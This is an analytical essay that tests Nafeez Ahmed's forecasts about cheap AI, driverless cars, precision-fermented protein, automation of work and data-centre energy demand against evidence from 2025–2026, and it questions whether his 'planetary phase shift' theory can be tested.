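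Seba's rule also compares a new technology with the one it replaces, while ARK's numbers compare AI with its own earlier price. To apply the rule, Ahmed would need to know what the same work costs when a person or an older program does it, and he never makes that comparison. The closest he comes is to note that chatbots could handle as many queries a day as Google's search engine. If chatbots are the disruptor, the incumbent is search, which was still growing in 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that revenue from search and related products rose 12% in a year. Google had built AI into its own business, and the rule doesn't allow for an incumbent adopting the new technology.

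### From cheap AI to driverless cars and robots

Ahmed expects cheaper AI to speed up the arrival of self-driving vehicles. He cites the entrepreneur Edwin Olson, who calculated in 2019 that the performance of self-driving systems was doubling every 16 months. At that rate, full autonomy would arrive around 2035. Ahmed moves the date to the early 2030s because cheaper AI should make driving data easier to analyse, though he doesn't calculate how many years this would save.

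Ahmed predicts that automation will start to disrupt manual jobs soon after it disrupts driving. He gives the date as the mid to late 2030s in his summary and as the late 2030s in the body of the essay. His prediction draws on the reasoning of Adam Dorr, the research director of RethinkX. Dorr expects engineers to adapt self-driving technology to many kinds of physical work, because a machine that stacks shelves or lays bricks, like a self-driving car, has to model its surroundings from sensor data and then act in them.

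AI would speed up changes in the other sectors along the way:

- In food, AI can test thousands of combinations of yeast to get more protein out of precision fermentation, a process in which modified microbes produce a chosen protein in a tank. Ahmed expects this to bring forward RethinkX's forecast that the dairy industry could collapse by 2030.
- In energy, AI can predict the output of solar panels and wind turbines and match it to demand, so that grids waste less electricity.
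- In materials, AI can narrow millions of candidates down to the few hundred or few dozen worth testing. It can also manage supply chains and predict when factory machines need maintenance.

Labour is one of the largest costs in the economy, so Ahmed thinks automating most manual work would remove one of the main limits on prosperity. He thinks the result could be either shared abundance or a new underclass, depending on how society reorganises itself.

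### Are driverless cars on schedule?

Driverless taxis have arrived early, on a small scale. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and by October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, as Hong reports. Waymo's research also gives some support to Ahmed's link between AI and driving. Using 500,000 hours of driving data, Waymo (2025) found that its models predict other road users' movements better as training computation increases, and that the improvement follows the same kind of curve as in language models.

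But self-driving cars are not yet a disruption in Seba's sense. Stewart (2025), in *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, estimates that about one in 30,000 miles driven in the United States in 2024 was autonomous, assuming that Waymo accounted for a quarter of the autonomous miles. If that share doubled every year, it would pass a tenth around 2036. That is later than Ahmed's forecast of the early 2030s, although faster growth could still meet it.

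Recent growth has been uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator figures to show that Waymo's rides in September 2026 were up 50% on a year earlier. Over the whole quarter, however, rides fell 3% from the previous quarter while the distance driven rose 18%, and nearly half of those miles had no passenger. Waymo's staff also helped cars remotely about four times per 100 rides.

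There is also no sign yet of a tenfold cost advantage. According to Hong, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other businesses and Waymo is paying to expand, so these figures don't show what it costs to run a taxi. Still, Seba's rule depends on cheap rides, and for now investors and lenders are paying for much of the expansion.

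### Did protein get as cheap as he expected?

Ahmed writes that the cost of precision-fermented protein had fallen from $1 million a kilogram in 2000 to $100. He repeats RethinkX's prediction that it would fall to about $10 by 2025, low enough to compete with dairy.

Most estimates from 2025 are higher, and they vary enormously. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal protein, reviewed the published cost models in *Driving down costs* (Eastham, Bess and colleagues, 2025). It found only four for precision fermentation, with results from under $20 to $14,000 a kilogram. The institute's European branch looked at 67 food molecules and judged that 16 might be viable at current prices. Its report *Pathfinding towards precision fermentation viability* (2025) gives the production cost of one group of relatively simple proteins as $24–33 a kilogram in one place and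 $32–122 in another. *The promise of precision fermentation*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, gives a cost of about €50 a kilogram even for a large plant with ambitious yields.

One supplier is more optimistic. An executive at a company that licenses fermentation technology says in an interview with Protein Production Technology that the company has matched the price of the main protein in whey. He has an interest in saying so, but companies keep their costs private, and those costs may be lower than the ones in published models.

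The price to beat is low. American whey protein concentrate cost between $1.52 and $2.18 a pound in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hyslop (2026), in *A new protein contender emerges as whey prices surge*. That is about $3.40 to $4.80 a kilogram, so even a $10 product would cost at least twice as much by weight. (Concentrate is only partly protein, which makes the real gap smaller.)

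Fermentation is making some progress, and The Every Company, which uses it to make egg-white protein, has arranged its first commercial-scale production in the United States. But Hyslop attributes much of the demand to the rising price of whey, whereas Ahmed expected the new product's falling cost to drive the change. *Are investors still interested in precision fermentation?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports that high production costs were still putting investors off in June 2026. Ahmed's suggestion that the disruption of animal farming could come "far earlier" than RethinkX had forecast now looks wrong.

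Ahmed's forecast for robots is harder to judge. He repeats ARK's prediction that industrial robots would become 50–60% cheaper by 2025, but he doesn't give a starting year or price, or say which robots it covers. Factories also have to pay to install and program a robot, so its price is only part of the total cost.

### AI itself became cheap and popular faster

Ahmed was too cautious about AI software. He put the cost of running a language model at about one cent per query and repeated ARK's forecast that a billion queries would eventually cost $650, a roughly 15,000-fold drop. ARK Invest (2024) later estimated from 2021 to 2023 prices that running costs were falling by about 86% a year. At that rate, the price would reach ARK's forecast in about five years, before 2030.

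A query in 2023 usually produced a short answer, while an agent in 2026 may work for hours on one request. A customer's bill can therefore rise even as the price of the same amount of text falls sharply.

Ahmed also expected AI to reach mass adoption over the next 10 to 15 years, which would mean between 2033 and 2038. By October 2026, Google's Gemini app alone had a billion users, according to Xinhua.

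### Why did office work come first?

Ahmed expected automation to hit manual work, but he thought there wasn't enough data to tell whether it would hit office and creative work at all. Some studies suggested that AI would help skilled workers such as software developers instead of replacing them. The first study of generative AI in a real company had found that it made novices more productive and did little for experienced staff.

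Ahmed had reasons to suspect otherwise. In the same essay, he lists "high-level coding" among the things that AI already did better than people. ARK's 2023 report, the source of his cost curves, also made large claims about office work. In the *FYI* podcast presenting the report, ARK Invest says that coding assistants were roughly doubling productivity. According to a passage in Fuller Treacy Money's *Big Ideas 2023*, ARK expected AI to make knowledge workers more than four times as productive by 2030. ARK sells investments in these technologies, which is a reason to discount its optimism, but it was right to focus on office work.

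According to the METR measurements that Bregman cites, by early 2026 AI could complete coding tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. AI had no comparable ability in manual work. Even automated driving, which Ahmed expected to lead to the automation of other manual work, was still spreading city by city.

The difference has a lot to do with how the two kinds of AI reach their users. A company can offer a better language model to a billion people almost at once, while Waymo has to buy cars, get permission for each new area and keep staff ready to help when a car gets stuck. Mistakes are also more serious on the road, because nobody can undo a collision the way a programmer can test and discard faulty code. Cost curves for computing leave out most of these factors, so they are a better guide to software than to physical work.

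A coding test measures what AI can do, but how many programmers lose their jobs also depends on whether employers use AI to cut staff or to build more software. The test results still weaken one of Ahmed's reassurances. He notes that when machines replaced farm labour, education helped people move into new industries that needed new skills. That worked because machines couldn't do the new jobs. If AI learns skilled office work before manual work, retraining for a desk job is a much less obvious solution.

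### Can AI get cheaper without getting better?

In his first essay of 2023, Ahmed wrote that the revolution behind chatbots was "already peaking" because larger models were bringing diminishing returns. In the second, he forecast that the cost and capabilities of generative AI would improve exponentially until 2030.

The part about cost is compatible with the first essay, in which Ahmed expected chatbots to transform the information sector even as their underlying method approached its limits. Pocket calculators became very cheap without getting much better at arithmetic, and they still changed how people worked. Similarly, if language models had stopped improving in 2023, companies could have kept making them cheaper and using them for more of the tasks they could already do, such as drafting letters and answering customers.

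Ahmed's forecasts for self-driving cars and general-purpose robots, by contrast, depend on AI becoming more capable, since no 2023 chatbot could drive a taxi at any price. He bases these forecasts on cost curves for language models, and Waymo found that its driving models improve with computing power in a similar way to language models. If he expected diminishing returns to soon stop progress in chatbots but not in other branches of AI, he needed to explain why.

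Ahmed's economic forecast is therefore more plausible without the claim that progress was peaking, and language models kept improving after 2023. But that progress also brought AI into skilled office work, where he had been least willing to make a prediction.

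## How do the essays connect AI to ecological and economic crises?

In *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, the 2023 sequel, Ahmed argues that AI's effect on whether civilisation recovers or collapses depends on who runs it. He expects regression and perhaps collapse if today's centralised institutions do, but thinks the same AI could help bring shared abundance within ecological limits if the organising system changes.

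Ahmed thinks AI is entering an economy that is already in trouble. Labour productivity has grown slowly since the crash of 2008, and he links this to declines since the 1970s in economic growth, manufacturing productivity and energy return on investment (EROI). Automating manual work would remove the limit that labour costs place on growth, but not the limit set by energy, because robots and data centres need power too. The hopeful half of his argument therefore depends on plentiful renewable electricity as well as AI.

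### Two outcomes from the same machines

In Ahmed's pessimistic scenario, companies automate manual work while ownership stays as it is. The owners keep most of the gains, and the people who lose their jobs become a "vast new global underclass". Poverty and dislocation then lead to conflict, and Ahmed finds it hard to imagine such a society avoiding regression and collapse.

Ahmed calls universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, a "band aid". It would give the underclass enough to live on and head off an uprising, but the gap in wealth would remain.

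Ahmed's difficulty imagining that such a society could last is weak evidence that it couldn't. Several Gulf monarchies have supported their citizens for decades with state-controlled oil income. Ahmed could reply that oil is in decline, but that wouldn't show that payments from a central owner are unsustainable. If a handful of AI companies became as rich as he fears, a government could tax them and pay everyone else for a long time. People might dislike living that way without their society collapsing.

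The good path starts in the other sectors, where individuals, households and businesses come to own the equipment that produces their energy, food, information and transport. This blurs the line between owners of capital and wage workers. Once machines do the manual work, people no longer need to do it to survive, and they have time for science, art and leisure. Ahmed says this would take new values, forms of government and economic rules. He doesn't say who would own the robots, or how people who own nothing would get a share of what the robots make. He presents abundance only as a possibility, so in his scheme a new organising system is necessary but may not be enough.

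### Does AI favour distributed control?

Ahmed writes that the "optimal design" of the new technologies will do much to move society away from central control and towards distributed networks. Solar power is the clearest example, since households can own the panels. In *Superabundance is Coming*, his summary of the *Foresight* paper, he also argues that as digital media and AI get cheaper, far more people will be able to produce information and distribute it widely.

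A student with a phone can use a leading AI model, but very few companies can afford the data centres needed to train one. No town or cooperative can match the tens of billions of dollars that Alphabet now invests every quarter.

Even the largest companies are short of computing power. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, the investor Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in the second quarter of 2026 that Amazon would not have enough capacity for its customers that year, and probably not in 2027. While computing power is scarce, its owners decide who gets it and at what price. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, which gives users more independence. But those companies still decide what to train and release, and the largest models need servers that households don't have.

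Ahmed's own history of the internet should have made him more cautious. The internet let almost anyone publish, yet he notes that big platforms came to dominate it, and he concedes that incumbents are benefiting most from AI. In *Superabundance is Coming* he also worries that "billionaire oligarchs" could own the clean energy system. If that can happen, solar technology doesn't determine who owns it.

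Ahmed's claim is only about "optimal" design, and what is optimal depends on whose interests you count. A design that suits households may not suit a company that makes money by controlling access, and the company often does the designing. The economics of the most capable AI currently push towards concentration, so distributed control would need political action.

### One transition among several

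In the 2024 draft of the *Foresight* paper, Ahmed treats AI as one of several simultaneous transitions that are speeding one another up. Cheap solar electricity powers data centres, and AI helps grid operators predict how much solar and wind power they will get. Cheaper electricity then lowers the cost of fermented protein. If that protein replaces livestock, it frees farmland for forests, which absorb carbon.

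The part about grids has some support. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* lists forecasting wind and solar output, monitoring transmission lines in real time and discovering new battery chemistries among AI's uses. But AI can also add to warming if data centres raise electricity demand faster than clean supply grows, because power companies then burn more gas.

The draft asks whether an automated economy would benefit a few people or everyone, and whether it would stay within planetary boundaries. These are nine limits that scientists have proposed on how far people can safely disturb systems such as the climate, fresh water and the oceans. Ahmed combines the two questions in his two outcomes, but the answers can differ, since a cooperative could share out the income from a gas-powered data centre and still heat the planet, while a monopoly could use solar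 power and keep all the money.

Ahmed counted six boundaries as crossed when he summarised the paper. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026) puts the number at seven for 2025 and applies the idea to AI. The group compares the computing capacity that companies plan to build with the amount that planetary and social limits would allow. Any excess could become "stranded", like oil reserves that their owners can't burn if governments enforce climate targets, and the group calls this a potential "Silicon Bubble". In this analysis, the growth of AI is part of the ecological problem, whereas Ahmed mostly treats AI as a tool that could serve either the old system or the new one.

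### Does Microsoft's $4 trillion show a dematerialising economy?

By the summer of 2025, Ahmed was interpreting each week's news as "signals" of the planetary phase shift. Several of the signals in *When Systems Crack*, the bulletin of about August 2025, concern AI. Ahmed says China's plan for governing AI covers model registration, algorithm testing and export restrictions. He takes the plan as a sign that states now compete over information systems as the politics of fossil fuels loses coherence.

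He also reports that intruders breached 141 million records worldwide in one week, and that a home-care agency in Ontario hid a cyberattack for three months. Ahmed thinks these cases show that institutions can't cope with old computer systems and "AI-enhanced" threats. He gives no evidence that AI played a part in either case.

Ahmed draws an ecological conclusion from Microsoft's market value briefly passing $4 trillion, a level only Nvidia had reached before. He reads this as capital leaving industries that need a lot of carbon, labour and equipment for businesses that need much less. He calls it a "thermodynamic signal" that markets are responding to the falling energy surplus from fossil fuels, and evidence of "dematerialised value creation".

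A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, not how much material it uses. If its value triples while its electricity use doubles, its electricity use per dollar of value falls by a third. That looks like dematerialisation, but the company uses twice as much electricity as before, and its effect on the climate depends on that total.

Microsoft wasn't using fewer physical resources either. The day before its value passed $4 trillion, it forecast more than $30 billion of capital spending for the next quarter, much of it for data centres. Nvidia's value comes largely from the chips used in them. Investors trying to escape an energy shortage would have had little reason to choose a business that needs ever more electricity.

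Data centres use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA. They accounted for only about 5% of the growth in the world's electricity use in 2024, so AI is not yet one of the main causes of the global energy problem. In its base case, the IEA expects data centres' consumption to roughly double between 2024 and 2030, to 945 terawatt-hours a year.

Data centres can take a much bigger share of electricity locally. The Irish Examiner opinion article *AI backlash is growing* gives a projection that they will use nearly 30% of Ireland's electricity by 2028. It adds that new legislation will let them build their own power supply outside the public grid, especially from gas.

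AI also competes with other industries for materials. Demand from data centres has made memory chips scarce and phones more expensive. This complicates Ahmed's hope of decentralised information, because many poorer people would rely on cheap phones to access AI.

In the United States, many people who live near data centres oppose new ones because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

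Ahmed saw that technology companies' valuations were fragile because the companies still depend on stable ecosystems and governments. "If the substrate collapses, so do the abstractions", he wrote. But he missed that these companies were adding to the strain on those ecosystems and governments.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben reads the AI boom in almost the opposite way from Ahmed. He suggests in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* that AI's main use may be to give the fossil fuel industry one last reason to expand. As an example, he notes that OpenAI chose John McCarrick, who championed natural gas in the first Trump administration, as its head of global energy policy. One appointment doesn't prove much, but the Irish plans for private gas plants fit McKibben's account better than Ahmed's.

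A few months earlier, in the spring, Ahmed's view had been closer to McKibben's. The standfirst of *Climate Paradox vs Planetary Phase Shift*, his reply to Tony Blair's institute, lists AI with carbon capture and nuclear power as doomed ways of trying "to keep fossil capitalism alive". This is hard to reconcile with his treating AI that summer as a sign of capital leaving fossil capitalism, unless he meant different uses of AI, and the bulletin doesn't draw that distinction.

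### Where would the electricity come from?

In the 2023 sequel, Ahmed discusses what AI can do for the energy sector but not how much energy AI needs. He partly corrects this omission a year later in *The End of Scarcity?*, where he calls AI energy-intensive and says that rapid progress will "only be feasible" with a vastly larger renewable system.

Ahmed proposes building enough solar and wind power to generate about three times existing demand. This system would still produce a useful amount of power on dull winter days, so it could run with up to 90% less battery storage. For most of the year it would also produce a surplus at almost no extra cost. He would use the surplus for computing, desalination, recycling and many other purposes.

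Computing may be a poor fit for that surplus. A company that has spent billions on chips wants to run them day and night, including in midwinter, so its data centre adds to demand at the worst time of year for the energy system. Meeting that demand requires more panels, turbines or storage. It would be easier to delay desalination until a sunny week.

AI has also advanced very quickly since 2024 without the system that Ahmed said it needed. If "feasible" means possible at all, he was wrong. The draft's weaker claim, that such progress will "only be sustainable" with surplus clean electricity, may yet prove right.

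Ahmed doesn't estimate in these essays how much electricity or water AI will need, or how many chips. He says that solar, wind and batteries need about 300 times less material and mining than fossil fuels, and he expects the economy to dematerialise while prosperity rises. But that figure compares ways of supplying energy and leaves out what people use the energy for, which might include powering millions of square metres of servers.

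### Could any evidence count against the theory?

In the August 2025 bulletin, Ahmed reports that the International Monetary Fund had raised its forecast for global growth. He interprets this as "involuntary degrowth", because the growth may hide a shrinking fossil economy. He also applies the term to a bad month for the British pound and to American manufacturers' warnings about their profits. If good and bad economic news both confirm the theory, neither is much evidence for it.

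Ahmed treats AI in the same way, counting data breaches as the old order breaking down and Google and Microsoft's signing of the European Union's code of practice for AI as a new one forming. He includes Chinese and European AI rules among the changes "bubbling up from the margins". These rules come from a one-party state and a bloc of 27 countries, so neither set is a good example of the decentralised institutions his theory calls for.

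The theory also allows for either collapse or a new cycle as the long-term result of the reorganisation stage, according to a passage of the published paper that appears in P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization*. Ahmed nevertheless maintains in *Superabundance is Coming* that he tested the theory against data and found it to be more than a metaphor. In the draft, he gathers evidence of crises and new technologies and matches it to the stages of the adaptive cycle. A stronger test would be to check whether the theory explains the evidence better than a rival does, such as the view that several separate problems have coincided with ordinary technological change.

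In the draft of *"Planetary phase shift" as a new systems framework* (2024), Ahmed wrote that the crises were "shown to be a symptom" of the last stages of industrial civilisation. The published abstract makes the slightly more cautious claim that they are "related to" those stages.

The philosopher Robert Drury King raised a related objection long before this paper. Reviewing *A User's Guide to the Crisis of Civilization* for the Marx & Philosophy Review of Books, he praised Ahmed's command of many fields but questioned whether Ahmed had "a clear and feasible notion of systematicity" that he applied to solving the crises. In other words, showing that everything is connected isn't enough, because a reformer also needs to know which connections to change and what would happen as a result. Ahmed has since added the adaptive cycle and phase transitions, which make his description of the system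 more precise. But a government still couldn't use them to work out how widely it would have to spread the ownership of AI to avoid the bad path.

Responses to the 2024 paper have mostly been summaries, and detailed scholarly criticism is hard to find. The International Environment Forum published a sympathetic summary, and a systems-thinking blog posted the abstract and asked readers what they thought. Ahmed reports coverage in 98 countries and about 500 million impressions after a publicity campaign with the Club of Rome.

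A more basic weakness of the bulletins as evidence is that they contain factual errors. In the August 2025 bulletin, Ahmed blames the Biden administration for rescinding all the federal offshore wind areas. The Trump administration, in office since January, did this, and the same bulletin describes Trump signing an executive order. Ahmed also names Ingrida Šimonytė as the Lithuanian prime minister who had just resigned, but that was Gintautas Paluckas; Šimonytė had left office in December 2024. Both events happened, but a quick check would have shown that Ahmed had the wrong people. The bulletins are useful for seeing how he applies his theory, but their facts need checking against other sources.

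In *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*, Ahmed more modestly admits that even the best models coupling human societies to the Earth would struggle to capture the phase shift quantitatively, and that he doesn't know how long it will take. His best reply to the charge that his framework is untestable is probably that it is a guide for planning, not a forecast of one outcome. A doctor may know that an illness has reached a crisis without knowing whether the patient will live. In the Club of Rome release, Ahmed does call the decline of industrial civilisation "inevitable", so he would be wrong if that civilisation carried on much as before. But because he gives no date, he can always say that the decline needs more time.

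Ahmed proposes a public dashboard that would track energy return on investment (EROI), temperature and extreme weather, the health of ecosystems, inequality, trust, and the adoption of key technologies. He suggests combining these indicators into a "phase shift index" that would show how fast civilisation is changing and in which direction. The index could test his theory only if he said in advance how much weight each indicator gets and what readings would prove him wrong. To cover AI, the dashboard would also need to track the share of computing power that the largest companies own and the share of data-centre electricity that comes from fossil fuels.

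The energy part of Ahmed's theory could be tested soon, because the projection he relies on implies that oil's energy return on investment (EROI) will fall to about 4 by 2030. If it turned out to be 10, his main explanation for the breakdown would be in serious doubt.

The claim about AI will take longer to test. The 2024 draft refers to the next two decades, so the mid-2040s would be a fair time to judge it. Ahmed would be wrong that centralised institutions can't manage AI without regression if, by then, a few companies still control the most capable AI but inequality has fallen, trust in institutions has risen and pressure on planetary boundaries has eased. A collapse under widely shared ownership would count against him less, because he never said that shared ownership would be enough to prevent one.
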